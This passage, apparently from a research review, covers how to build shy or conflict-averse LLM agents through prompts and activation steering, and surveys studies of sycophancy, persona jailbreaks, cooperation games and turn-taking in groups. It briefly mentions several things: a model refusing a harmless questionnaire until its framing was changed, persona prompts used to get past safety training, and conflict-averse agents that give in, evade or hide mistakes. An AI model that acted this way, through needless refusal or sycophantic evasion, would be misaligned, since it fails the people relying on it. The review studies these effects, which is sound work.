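Jain and colleagues conclude that the model is conflict-avoidant by default, and suggest that training on human feedback made it so. Their evidence is weaker than the 84.7 per cent suggests. The baseline was itself a persona, with an instruction to hold its ground, so it doesn't show how the model behaves with no persona at all. The conflict-avoidant persona was the nearest of three to the baseline, but it could still be far away, and its prompt may just have shifted the activations least. The baseline also didn't behave like a conflict avoider. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o mini rated its replies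 0.41 for conflict aversion, while all three agreeable personas scored 1.00 or just below. The study covers only one small model, from 2024.

The judges' results matter more to anyone who has only transcripts. GPT-4o mini identified the conflict-avoidant persona 18.7 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and labelled it as the warm one 51 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was better at identifying the conflict-avoidant persona but worse at identifying the warm one. The judges' overall accuracy was almost the same, at 57.5 and 57.8 per cent.

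Both judges easily detected that the model was giving in. GPT-4o mini scored the conflict-avoidant persona 0.87 for overall sycophancy, compared with 0.35 for the baseline. But the text did not show why the model gave in. A developer who asks a judge to rate transcripts for "conflict aversion" will therefore get high scores for agents that are merely friendly or flattering.

An agent's reason for giving in affects what it does next. A furniture buyer that pays £18,000 out of warmth towards a pleasant supplier might well hold out against a rude one, while a frightened buyer would give in to the rude one first. The developer can't tell them apart by reading a single transcript more closely, and has to test the agent with both suppliers.

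### The Assistant Axis

To find out where a model's default character lies among all the characters it can play, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model they did the following:

1. Write five system prompts for every role, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive.
2. Have the model answer the same 240 questions with each prompt, which gives 1,200 answers per role, and discard those that a judge finds out of character.
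3. Average the activations across the remaining answers, so that each role becomes a point.
4. Repeat the questions with no role, or with a prompt such as "Respond as yourself", to get a point for the default assistant.
5. Subtract the average of the role points from the default point.

The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis. The further the activations lie along it, the more the model is behaving as its default self. This axis closely matches the direction in which the roles differ most, which the researchers found separately. Consultants and reviewers lie near the default end, while ghosts, bards and hermits lie at the other.

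The axis measures distance from the default rather than any particular trait, but a further experiment connects it to shyness. Lu and colleagues took the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which had not gone through post-training, pushed their activations towards the assistant end, and had them complete sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Both models listed more agreeable traits, such as friendly and kind. Gemma also listed fewer extraverted traits and fewer neurotic ones, such as anxious.

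In Gemma, the assistant's character therefore already has the low extraversion and high agreeableness of a shy, conflict-averse agent, but it works against the high neuroticism. Adding "quiet" and "considerate" to the prompt of such a model changes little, so most of the change has to come from "anxious". Llama's self-descriptions instead became lower in openness, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

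Models also move along the axis during ordinary conversations. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, and gave the model they were studying no system prompt. All three models they studied stayed near the default end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or questioned them about the nature of AI.

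The model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message. A numerical summary of that message's meaning accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model at the default end. It moved away from that end when users confided their distress or demanded to know what being a model feels like.

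The researchers describe post-training as tying a model only loosely to its default character. The subject of a conversation could therefore affect a shy agent as much as its prompt does. Bounded tasks such as purchasing keep a model near its default, so a purchasing agent's shyness may be hard to sustain. Users talk to a companion app about loneliness and heartbreak, which could weaken the tie to the default and make a shy character more extreme. However, the conversations they studied had no assigned persona, so they show only how the default shifts.

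Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made models more likely to take on a role. When Qwen was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After a moderate push, it said it was born in São Paulo. After a stronger push, its answers became mystical.

### What post-training resists

The pull of the default character is easiest to measure with characters that contradict it. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. The models continued scenes from fiction as 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and judge models deducted points for anything out of character. Portrayals of moral paragons averaged 3.21 and those of flawed but good people 3.14, compared with 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop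 was between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. Letting the models reason before they answered didn't help.

In one scene, two schemers are supposed to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with insults and physical threats, so the characters were still hostile but no longer cunning. A shy character could go wrong in a similar way, by stammering but still talking freely.

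Shyness isn't a vice, so a shy character should be easier for the model to play than a villain. But people who avoid conflict often do things that a helpful and honest assistant shouldn't. They invent an excuse to leave, agree to a plan they don't intend to follow, or keep quiet about a mistake that needs fixing. The traits that lowered villains' scores the most were hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. Training may therefore work against a prompt for a conflict-averse agent when the prompt calls for evasion, even if the model can easily portray blushing and apologies.

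The figures for single traits are mixed, however. Loyal paragons lost about as many points (3.43) as manipulative egoists (3.42), so whether a word sounds morally good or bad can't be the whole explanation.

Yi and colleagues tested only finished models, and villains may just be hard to write. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, examined the effect of training more directly by comparing two versions of OLMo 3.1 32B. The first had learned only from examples of good replies. The second had also had preference training, which teaches a model to favour replies that people or graders prefer. Both versions acted out scenes with three characters, and a judge scored them.

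| Scenes with | Fidelity to character, before | Fidelity to character, after | Overall score, before | Overall score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly moral characters | 15.88 | 16.67 | 19.70 | 25.42 |
| Mostly immoral characters | 13.44 | 7.01 | 15.37 | 17.79 |

Preference training improved the scenes overall but roughly halved the fidelity of the immoral characters. The overall gap between the two kinds of scene widened from under 5 points to 7.63, but part of it existed before preference training, so the training can't be the only cause. Jun and colleagues point out that stories about cruelty and manipulation may also be harder to write. The comparison covers only one model family.

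The study's most useful result for trait instructions comes from breaking the character profiles into fields. In tests on five models, performance fell most when the immoral content was in a character's motivations, especially its goals and morality, and stayed fairly stable when it was in personality traits such as extraversion and neuroticism. A model can apparently play a gloomy or nervous character without much trouble but has difficulty playing one with immoral goals. An instruction like "You are timid" should therefore meet little resistance. "Your only aim is to get out of this conversation" gives the agent a goal that conflicts with being helpful, and post-training is more likely to weaken it.

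Jun and colleagues also found that presenting a profile as a list of fields or as a continuous narrative made little difference when both contained the same facts. Konnelly and colleagues' structured file for their anxious customer did much better than a plain description, but it also contained more information.

A model's default character also includes a way of handling conflict. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan et al., 2026) collected 1,834 dilemmas from Indonesian news. Five Indonesians answered each one by choosing among four options, which the researchers had labelled with the Thomas-Kilmann conflict styles. Models received the dilemmas without the options and wrote their own answers, which GPT-4o mini sorted into the same styles. Most models collaborated in the great majority of cases, often more than 75 per cent. The human participants also collaborated most often, but their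 answers were spread more evenly across the five styles. The tendency to collaborate was strongest in large commercial models such as GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max. Some smaller models with extra training on Southeast Asian text avoided conflict and competed more often, as the human participants did.

These models were not strictly in their default state, because the prompt told them to answer as an Indonesian citizen guided by Pancasila, the state's five founding principles. One of these is national unity, which may favour a solution that suits everybody. The comparison with people is also uneven. Participants chose from four options, which represented four different styles in 92 per cent of the dilemmas, so they could choose collaboration only when it was one of the options. A model could write a collaborative answer every time.

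A model that chooses collaborating, an assertive style, may still avoid conflict by default, because nobody in these dilemmas argues with it and it can propose a solution that pleases everyone without meeting resistance. The same model could recommend a frank discussion in a written dilemma and still give way to a pushy teammate. A developer who wants a conflict-averse agent should therefore test it against an opponent, because without one the default answer is likely to be a sensible plan for both sides.

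### Prompting and steering

A system prompt can influence a model's activations only through text, whereas steering changes them directly while the model is writing. In *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) applied steering to neurons, the small units inside each layer that switch on for only some inputs.

They had Llama 3 8B answer thousands of questions, first with a prompt for one end of a trait, such as anxiety, and then with a prompt for the other, such as calm. They counted a neuron as an anxiety neuron if it was active at least 10 percentage points more often with the anxious prompt than with the calm one. About 20,000 neurons passed this test for each trait. To make the model anxious without a trait instruction, they boosted the anxiety neurons and switched off the calm neurons.

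Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, found that the relevant neurons differ from one topic to another. Their version sorts the neurons by 30 topics and boosts those that belong to the topics closest to the current question. They compared it with Deng and colleagues' method and with two kinds of prompt. One contained a single adjective, and the other a detailed description that ChatGPT had written. A judge rated how strongly the answers expressed each end of the trait, up to 5 points per end, so that 10 is a perfect score. These are the results for neuroticism:

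| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one adjective | 7.18 | 8.74 | 8.95 |
| Prompt with a detailed description | 9.54 | 9.45 | 9.55 |
| Neuron steering | 9.92 | 9.96 | 9.99 |
| Neuron steering by topic | 9.94 | 10.00 | 9.98 |

The single adjective did worst in all three models, but a better description closed most of the gap. For agreeableness in Llama 3 8B, though, the single adjective scored 9.72, slightly ahead of both kinds of steering.

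Human judges saw less difference between steering and a detailed prompt. Deng and colleagues' judges preferred steering for neuroticism but ranked the two almost level across all traits. Wei and colleagues' judges ranked the detailed prompt second, behind the version of steering that takes account of the topic and ahead of Deng and colleagues' steering. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models online rarely provide. For most developers, a few more sentences in the system prompt will achieve nearly as much.

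Steering has side effects too. In tests by Deng and colleagues, raising neuroticism reduced scores on general benchmarks more than changing any other trait. The model's explanations became anxious and unsure, and more of its answers were wrong. Wei and colleagues report that steering can make a model worse at following instructions, and that a model steered towards low openness may refuse to engage. A model steered towards neuroticism still gave much calmer answers than average to questions about history and nostalgia, so a shy agent may sound nervous on some subjects and composed on others.

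Jun and colleagues tried a method between prompting and steering. The model calculates next-token probabilities twice, once with the full character profile and once with a profile that leaves out the immoral fields, and then exaggerates the difference. In Qwen3 8B, this raised the fidelity of immoral characters from 6.39 to 14.38. The same method might strengthen a field for shyness, but they used it only on immoral fields.

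Steering can also hold a model close to its default. Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from falling below a set level on the Assistant Axis. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that use a persona to get around safety training, without lowering scores on the benchmarks they chose. Such a limit could also weaken a harmless shy persona.

All these scores can favour a caricature over a believable person, because the judge gives the most points to the most pronounced trait. Deng and colleagues print an example in which Llama 3 8B is asked whether it would start a conversation with an influential person at a social event. With the prompt "You are an extraverted and neurotic person", the model effusively says yes. Its answer includes a stage direction in which it hyperventilates, a reminder to itself to calm down, and a list of the benefits for its career. The steered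 model's answer also leans towards yes, but then expresses worry about being dull and saying something stupid.

The researchers object that the first answer lacks neuroticism. It sounds anxious, but the anxiety doesn't affect the decision, which is confident. This persona was partly extraverted, so a yes was reasonable. If a shy agent gave the same answer, it would mean that the instruction had changed only the wording.

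A second pair of answers, from a neurotic and agreeable persona, comes closer to conflict aversion. A friend asks to borrow money that the character has saved for a course or a holiday. In the prompted model's answer, the character grumbles about the hassle of cancelling and feels bad about refusing, while in the steered model's, the character imagines lying awake with guilt. Neither answer, as printed, reaches a decision about whether to lend the money.

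## Whether assigned traits change choices or only self-descriptions

To find out whether a trait instruction affects decisions, researchers need tasks that end in a choice, because a model can write a whole paragraph expressing guilt about a loan without saying yes or no. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) combined such tasks with questionnaires and concluded that an assigned personality changes what a model reports about itself but has little or no consistent effect on what it does. Other experiments contradict the finding about behavior. In some, a few words about agreeableness greatly changed the model's choices, though not always in the way agreeableness affects people's choices.

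### The Personality Illusion

Han and colleagues tested 12 instruction-tuned models, meaning models that had gone through post-training. Six were small, such as Llama 3 8B, and six were large, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. Each model filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. It then did four tasks adapted from psychology:

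- **Risk-taking.** Some of 32 face-down cards earn points, while the others lose points and end the game. The model chooses how many to turn over.
- **Stereotyping.** The model assigns words such as "gentle" and "hostile" to one of two social groups.
- **Honesty.** The model answers a factual question and rates its confidence, then rates it again when shown its answer. This gives two measures, one of overconfidence and one of inconsistency.
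- **Sycophancy.** The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then receives the dilemma again from a user who prefers the opposite answer, and the researchers record whether it switches.

Earlier research on people suggests that certain traits go with certain behaviours; agreeable people, for example, tend to conform more. The models' self-reports were a poor guide to what they did. Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those matched the direction found in people, which is about what chance would produce. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance.

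That result concerns the models' default characters. A trait instruction might change a model's behaviour even if the model's self-report doesn't predict that behaviour, so Han and colleagues also assigned personas, with prompts such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They phrased the instruction in three ways, each with three sets of adjectives, and compared the results with those from neutral prompts. They tested the agreeable persona on the sycophancy task and a disciplined, goal-oriented persona on the card game.

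To measure the effect, they used logistic regression, which here works backwards from a score to the chance that the model had the persona:

> log(odds that the persona is present) = constant + coefficient × score + controls

The odds are the chance that the persona is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The score is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. Raising the score by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient. The table shows this for the agreeable persona, starting from a 50 per cent chance that it is present.

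| Score that rises by one standard deviation | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | New chance that the persona is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported agreeableness, lowest estimate | 3.6 | 37 | 97% |
| Self-reported agreeableness, highest estimate | 4.4 | 81 | 99% |
| Sycophancy, lowest estimate | −0.05 | 0.95 | 49% |
| Sycophancy, highest estimate | 0.32 | 1.38 | 58% |

Questionnaire answers identify the persona almost every time, while responses to the sycophancy task identify it only slightly more often than guessing would. The disciplined persona produced the same contrast, with coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9 for self-reported self-regulation but only −0.14 to 0.20 for risk-taking.

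A coefficient of this kind measures how easy the persona is to detect, not how much more often an agreeable agent gives in. The regression for self-reports also included all six trait scores, while the one for behaviour included only one. This difference is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the two sets of coefficients.

### How far the result reaches

The models were already agreeable before they were assigned the agreeable persona. Han and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models report more agreeableness and less neuroticism than the same models before post-training. If a model already tends to switch its answer when a user disagrees, an instruction to be agreeable can add little. A disagreeable or anxious persona would have been a more demanding test, but the study included neither.

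The adjectives were also only loosely related to the task. A compassionate character, for example, might stick to its answer because it cares about the people in the dilemma. The models had little reason to resist or to yield, because the dilemmas had no objectively correct answer and the user offered only an opinion. Testing only two personas and two behaviours can't rule out an effect on an agent that has to ask a stranger for help or refuse a manager's request.

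Han and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. In that text, a model could consider what an agreeable person would do, or conclude that its personality is irrelevant to the question.

Two 2026 papers support the general finding with more models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* gave 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, the questionnaires and the tasks in separate sessions, so that a model's answers were not available to it during the tasks. It found that personas often made self-reports more varied and more stable but did not generally restore the link between self-reports and behaviour. *ActTraitBench* found that behaviour strayed further from the assigned persona than self-reports did in 12 of 14 models. This is a weaker result than finding no effect, since behaviour can move towards the persona and still fall short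 of it.

Asking an agent how it would behave doesn't help much either. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict their own behaviour in nine tests, including whether they would give in to pushback. The models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well as their answers about themselves, which differed mainly in being more flattering.

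### Cooperation and betrayal

The prisoner's dilemma gives a model a choice with consequences. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play ten-round games against each of five simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. The other two started by cooperating, but one then copied the model's previous move, and the other defected in every round after the model's first defection.

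The researchers first gave each model the Big Five Inventory 20 times. All three scored about 4.25 for agreeableness, compared with a human average of 3.66. When a model's own scores were added to its prompt, it cooperated at least as much as before, although the scores only described its default character. Without this profile, GPT-5 often defected in the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. With it, GPT-5 almost always cooperated with the three cooperative programs.

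Sakai and colleagues then set one trait at a time to 1 or 5. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. With agreeableness at 5, GPT-4o cooperated more even with the programs that exploited it, and earned less than in any other personality condition. GPT-5 was more selective and lost less. The direction of these effects matches research on people, in which agreeable participants cooperate more and are easier to exploit.

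A drop to zero cooperation is clearly a change in choices, but the wording of the prompt made it likely. The prompt explained each score in a sentence. Low agreeableness meant "strongly prioritizing self-interest and being confrontational", and high agreeableness meant being "highly cooperative", in a game where one of the two moves was called "Cooperate". The prompt also told the model to consider its personality when making decisions, which made these descriptions close to behavioural rules.

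Extraversion and neuroticism, the traits most closely tied to shyness, made little difference in GPT-4o and GPT-5. The trait descriptions mentioned solitude, worry and stress, none of which favours either move in the game. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of agents making clinical decisions, cites a similar finding that the persona effects that survive a change of story come from descriptions whose words correspond to actions. The game also gave agents no social contact to be shy about, because their opponents were programs that never spoke. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do after thinking longer.

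Besta, Chandran and colleagues (2025), in *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, added conversation to the game. They assigned personalities from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or distinctions. Psychologists have criticised it as unreliable. The GPT-4o agents exchanged one message before each round and were told they didn't have to do what they announced. "Thinking" types, who are supposed to decide by logic, defected in about 90 per cent of rounds, compared with about 50 per cent for "feeling" types, who are supposed to put empathy first. Here too the description suggests a move, since defecting is the logical choice in any single round, where it earns more whatever the other player does.

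Introverted agents did what they had announced 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for extraverted ones. Besta and colleagues relate this to the idea that introverts are more reserved and cautious, but they didn't compare the agents with human players, so the result matches a description of introverts rather than their observed behaviour. The figure also counts an agent as honest if it announces a defection and then defects, so introverted agents may keep their word more often without being gentler.

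### Unfair offers and orders to hurt someone

Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) used two classic experiments in *Assessing Social Alignment*. They described the personalities with the graded adjectives of Serapio-García and colleagues. One experiment involved a single partner, and the other involved two people who wanted opposite things, so an agreeable participant could please only one of them.

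In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10. The other can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Seven models played the second role, with agreeableness or openness set to each of nine levels and 50 runs for each combination of level and offer. Models set to be agreeable accepted unfair offers more often, as agreeable people do. Models set to be open accepted them less often in every case, although open people accept them more often.

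The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each level of agreeableness. Only in GPT-4 did every step up the scale increase acceptance. In the other models, acceptance sometimes fell when the agreeableness adjectives became stronger, so changing "very" to "extremely" isn't a reliable way to make an agent more yielding.

The other experiment was Stanley Milgram's 1960s study of obedience. An experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. At 315 volts the learner pounds on the wall and then stops responding. In the original, the learner was an actor and the shocks were fake.

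Zakazov and colleagues turned the procedure into a story. A line at the start described the teacher's personality, and at each stage the model wrote what the teacher did next. A judge model classified the teacher's response as obeying, hesitating or quitting. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter repeated the order, and the run ended after more than five failed attempts at one stage. The table shows the average stage at which the teacher stopped, over 50 runs per personality.

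| Model | No personality | Least agreeable | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 |

With GPT-4o, all of the most agreeable teachers quit before the learner pounded on the wall. They disobeyed more than once per stage on average, compared with 0.3 times for the least agreeable teachers. The results were similar with a different introduction to the story.

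In a human version of the experiment, more agreeable participants gave stronger shocks, presumably because they found it hard to defy the experimenter. Agreeable GPT-4o teachers showed the opposite pattern, siding with the learner, apologising and expressing remorse. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the models treated agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the teacher was. Some of the adjectives for low agreeableness simply describe a bad person, which encourages this reading.

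This result is a problem for anyone who wants a conflict-averse agent, because the instruction had a very large effect on behaviour but produced an agent that stands up to authority. "Very agreeable" didn't specify whom to agree with, and the model sided with the victim. A conflict-averse teacher would probably have kept pressing the switch despite being distressed about it.

The models were writing a story about a character called "The Teacher", so the results show what they predict such a character would do. An agent with real tools might act differently. Post-training also matters, since the agreeable prompt had a much larger effect on a later version of GPT-4o than on an earlier one.

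### Putting off a phone call

Most agents spend their time on ordinary work, where shyness would show in what they do first and what they postpone. Newsham and Prince (2025), in *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, studied this in decoy agents, which imitate office workers on a fake computer network to keep hackers busy. They generated 500 daily schedules containing tasks such as email, meetings, calls and lunch. At every step, the agent received its personality, the time, and the remaining and completed tasks, and had to return only the code of the task it would do next, so its personality could show only in that choice.

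Newsham and Prince assigned agents the high or low end of one Big Five trait at a time and compared them with an agent that had no assigned personality. GPT-4o's choices mostly fitted the traits. Conscientious agents scheduled work earlier. Extraverted agents did the same with meetings, calls and team tasks, while introverted agents postponed social tasks and started with reading or time alone. These choices match what psychologists would expect of people, although the researchers had no human schedules for comparison.

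They also measured how far each agent departed from the planned order, on a scale where 0 means no change. GPT-4o scored 0.25 without a personality, 0.81 as an introvert and 0.79 as an extravert. Agreeable and neurotic agents scored about 0.6. Even an emotionally stable agent, whose personality gives no obvious reason to rearrange a day, scored 0.46. Assigning any personality seems to disturb the schedule, so a difference from the baseline isn't enough to show the effect of a particular trait. The evidence for that comes from which tasks moved and in which direction. GPT-3.5 scored 0.78 even without a personality, and assigned traits made little further difference.

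The rules didn't allow the introverted agent to skip a task, so it could postpone the phone call but had to make it eventually. The study therefore can't show whether the agent would have avoided the call altogether, which is the more harmful habit in a shy agent. The agent also only had to pick the call from a list, not speak to anyone.

### Questionnaire, dialogue and memory

An agent that works for more than a few minutes usually keeps notes on what has happened, and a trait may affect these notes more than what the agent says in conversation. *Personalities at Play* (Samadi and Nixon, 2026) compared questionnaires, dialogue and memory in AI teammates.

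GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3 were each given the questionnaire with all 32 combinations of high and low traits. Without a system prompt, Claude refused every time, but it stopped refusing when a sentence placed it in a team of peers. On the five-point scale, traits set to high averaged 4.74 and traits set to low averaged 1.71. The difference was 8.3 standard deviations, whereas psychologists usually consider 0.8 large.

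Adding definitions of the traits, or definitions with six facets each, made no significant difference to the scores (p = 0.90; below 0.05 usually counts as significant). This test compared average scores, so changes at the high and low ends could cancel out, but the gap between high and low was also similar for all three kinds of prompt, at 7.9 to 8.7 standard deviations. When Wei and colleagues had a judge rate written answers instead, a detailed description of neuroticism worked clearly better than a single adjective. A questionnaire leaves less room for improvement, because a model that knows what "high extraversion" means can already give nearly perfect answers.

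Samadi and Nixon replayed 20 student discussions to GPT-4o mini, with one personality trait set to high and the others to medium. At each turn, the agent could add a message or stay silent. A program then counted words associated with each trait. The extraverted agent used slightly more words for positive emotion and togetherness, but the differences were only about 0.1 standard deviations. The agreeable and neurotic agents' wording showed no significant sign of their traits.

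Each agent also wrote a memory entry every 20 messages. In these entries, the neurotic agent used more anxious words than the others, by 1.87 standard deviations, and the agreeable agent used more words about helping and caring, by 0.87 standard deviations.

Samadi and Nixon see memory as the place where personality becomes visible. A simpler explanation is that the agent had to include a summary "from the personality's perspective" and a personal reflection in each entry. This is similar to a questionnaire, where the model also describes itself. The notes could still influence later decisions, since the agent read them before each turn, but the experiment gives no sign that the anxiety in them appeared in the conversation.

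In the dialogue, the agents did differ in one choice, which was how often to speak. The extraverted agent spoke 2,004 times and the neurotic one 1,352 times, so the trait affected how often the agent spoke more than how it sounded. However, the program applied different thresholds for speaking to different personalities, and those thresholds, rather than the trait words, may have made the neurotic agent speak less.

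### Traits measured from actions

All these experiments start with a trait from human psychology and look for it in a task. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with behavior instead. For *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, they collected 345,667 records of agents at work, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task, and looked for habits that a model kept from one kind of task to another. The models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3.

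From a sample of 27,803 records, they calculated 318 features. Some described actions, such as how often an agent plans or what it does after planning, and others described word use. They adjusted each feature for the task and for the program that ran the agent, then kept only the features that passed three tests:

1. **Split-half reliability.** Take all the runs of one model on one kind of task, divide them at random into two halves, and average the feature in each half. Do this for every pairing of model and task, and calculate the correlation *r* between the two sets of averages. Because each half contains only half the data, correct the result to 2*r*/(1 + *r*). The feature passes at 0.7 or more, which requires an *r* of about 0.54. A habit that appears in only a few odd runs fails.
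2. **Agreement across tasks.** Check whether the models that score high on one kind of task also score high on another. The average correlation between tasks must be at least 0.3.
3. **Differences between models.** At least 10 per cent of the variation in the feature must lie between models rather than between runs of the same model.

Only 79 features remained, and the researchers used a statistical method to group those that rose and fell together into six traits, which they named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Self-reports barely matched these traits. The correlation between self-reported extraversion and the energetic trait was 0.07, while in people a self-reported trait and a matching behaviour correlate at about 0.30.

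The trait names may make the mismatch look worse than it is. An "energetic" agent writes things like "let me check" and "Great", which has little to do with enjoying company. The "responsible" trait, which the researchers matched with agreeableness, depends on words such as "we", "please" and "thanks". A low correlation could mean that models describe themselves badly or that the two tests measure different things.

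Zhao and colleagues measured the models' own habits, but a developer could apply the same tests to an assigned trait by treating the shy and neutral versions of an agent as two different models. The developer might count how often each version asks another person for missing information. If the shy version asks less often in both halves of its runs and across purchasing, scheduling and research tasks, the instruction has changed a habit. If it asks less often only when buying chairs, the cause may be something in that task.

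## Whether a shy agent can stay silent in a group

A language model writes something every time a program calls it, so an agent in a group can stay silent only if the program skips it or accepts "nothing to add" as an answer. Otherwise, a shy agent has to speak, and its shyness can affect only how it speaks. Programs that run group conversations usually use one of three designs: fixed turns, bidding for the next turn, or a private evaluation followed by a decision about whether to speak.

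### Fixed turns

In the simplest design, the program calls each agent in order and adds its answer to the shared conversation. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) used this design for debates over multiple-choice questions. Two copies of a weaker model, such as GPT-4o mini, debated with one stronger model, either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash. Each agent spoke once per round for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round counted as the group's.

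Some agents had a low-extraversion prompt with the instruction to present their reasoning "in a reserved and cautious manner". They couldn't skip a turn, because every reply had to contain an answer and a justification. The clearest effect of the prompt was that they generally wrote shorter justifications than agents prompted for high extraversion.

Xu and colleagues also measured influence by checking whose answer the group adopted on questions where the two sides had disagreed beforehand. Prompting a side for either high or low extraversion reduced its influence by 3 to 4 percentage points, so being reserved can't explain the loss. Agreeableness had a larger effect. Prompting the stronger agent to accommodate others and favour compromise reduced its influence by 11 points and the group's accuracy by 5.

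Speaking order had the largest effect. Without any personality prompt, the stronger agent won 80 per cent of disagreements when it spoke first and 59 per cent when it spoke last. A shy agent that is allowed to wait may therefore lose influence just by speaking late.

A program can also make an agent speak without assigning it turns. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran agents on Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit but for AI agents. One agent, Oracle, had instructions to speak rarely and make about one post or comment in a long session. But a routine shared by all the agents required it to find three interesting posts and comment in every session, and sessions started about every 20 minutes for a week.

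Oracle averaged 9.3 words per post or comment, compared with 91.9 for an agent with the default personality. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wilson and colleagues don't report how often each agent posted, so Oracle may have followed the routine but written very short comments, or it may have skipped some sessions. Its character was also calm and certain, so it was closer to an introvert than to a shy person.

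### Bidding for the floor

Bidding lets agents compete for each turn to speak. In *Who Speaks Next?* (2024), agents play the characters in a murder mystery. At the start of every turn, each agent plans its next move, chooses "speak" or "listen", and rates the importance of speaking from 0 to 9. The rating is supposed to reflect the remark's urgency and relevance, as well as the character's personality.

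A shy agent can choose to listen or make a low bid. But a low bid can mean either that an agent is reluctant to speak or that it has little to say. A timid agent that has found the murder weapon might bid 4, weighing the importance of the discovery against its reluctance to speak, and so might a confident agent with a dull remark. If the highest bid wins, the shy agent's chances of speaking also depend on the other agents' bids, so it could speak often in a group where everyone else is even more timid.

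### A private evaluation before speaking

The third design has the agent write a private thought before it decides whether to speak. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) describes a framework that works as follows:

1. A new message or a ten-second pause triggers the process.
2. The agent retrieves relevant memories and writes several short thoughts.
3. A language model rates the motivation to express each thought from 1 to 5, after considering reasons for and against.
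4. If anyone may speak, the agent expresses its highest-rated thought, provided the rating reaches a threshold. Interrupting someone else's turn has a threshold of its own.
5. If no thought reaches the threshold, the agent either makes a quick remark, with a probability the developer sets, or stays silent.

This design can distinguish a shy agent from one that has nothing to say, because only the shy agent's private record contains a remark that it held back.

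The reasons for and against speaking came from a study of 24 people who chatted in groups of three and then explained why they had spoken or stayed silent. The researchers grouped the explanations into eight factors, including relevance, urgency and letting others have a turn. Fear of being judged, the core of shyness, is not one of the eight, perhaps because most participants knew one another fairly well. An agent that uses only these factors can be quiet, but a developer who wants it to be shy has to add a fear of being judged.

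Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Before-Speak*, included something close to that fear. They simulated town hall meetings about a requirement to install solar panels, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. After every public remark, all the agents updated a private state, which included whether they wanted to speak and two groups of ratings:

- **Dissonance** combined how strongly the discussion conflicted with the agent's opinion, how much tension this caused, and how motivated the agent was to reduce it.
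- **Silence pressure** combined how hostile the room seemed to the agent's opinion and how much the agent risked isolation by expressing it.

In one version of the meeting, agents spoke in rotation. In the other, they requested a turn, and the program chose the agent with the shortest estimated thinking time. When no agent chose to speak, the program allowed the silence in some runs and made a randomly selected agent talk in others.

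In rotation, a rise of 0.1 in dissonance, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied the odds of wanting to speak by 4.34. The same rise in silence pressure multiplied them by 0.24. For an agent with a 50 per cent chance of wanting to speak, the rise in dissonance would increase that chance to 81 per cent, and the rise in silence pressure would reduce it to 19 per cent. Both effects were weaker when agents asked for the floor themselves, with multipliers of about 2.1 and 0.48.

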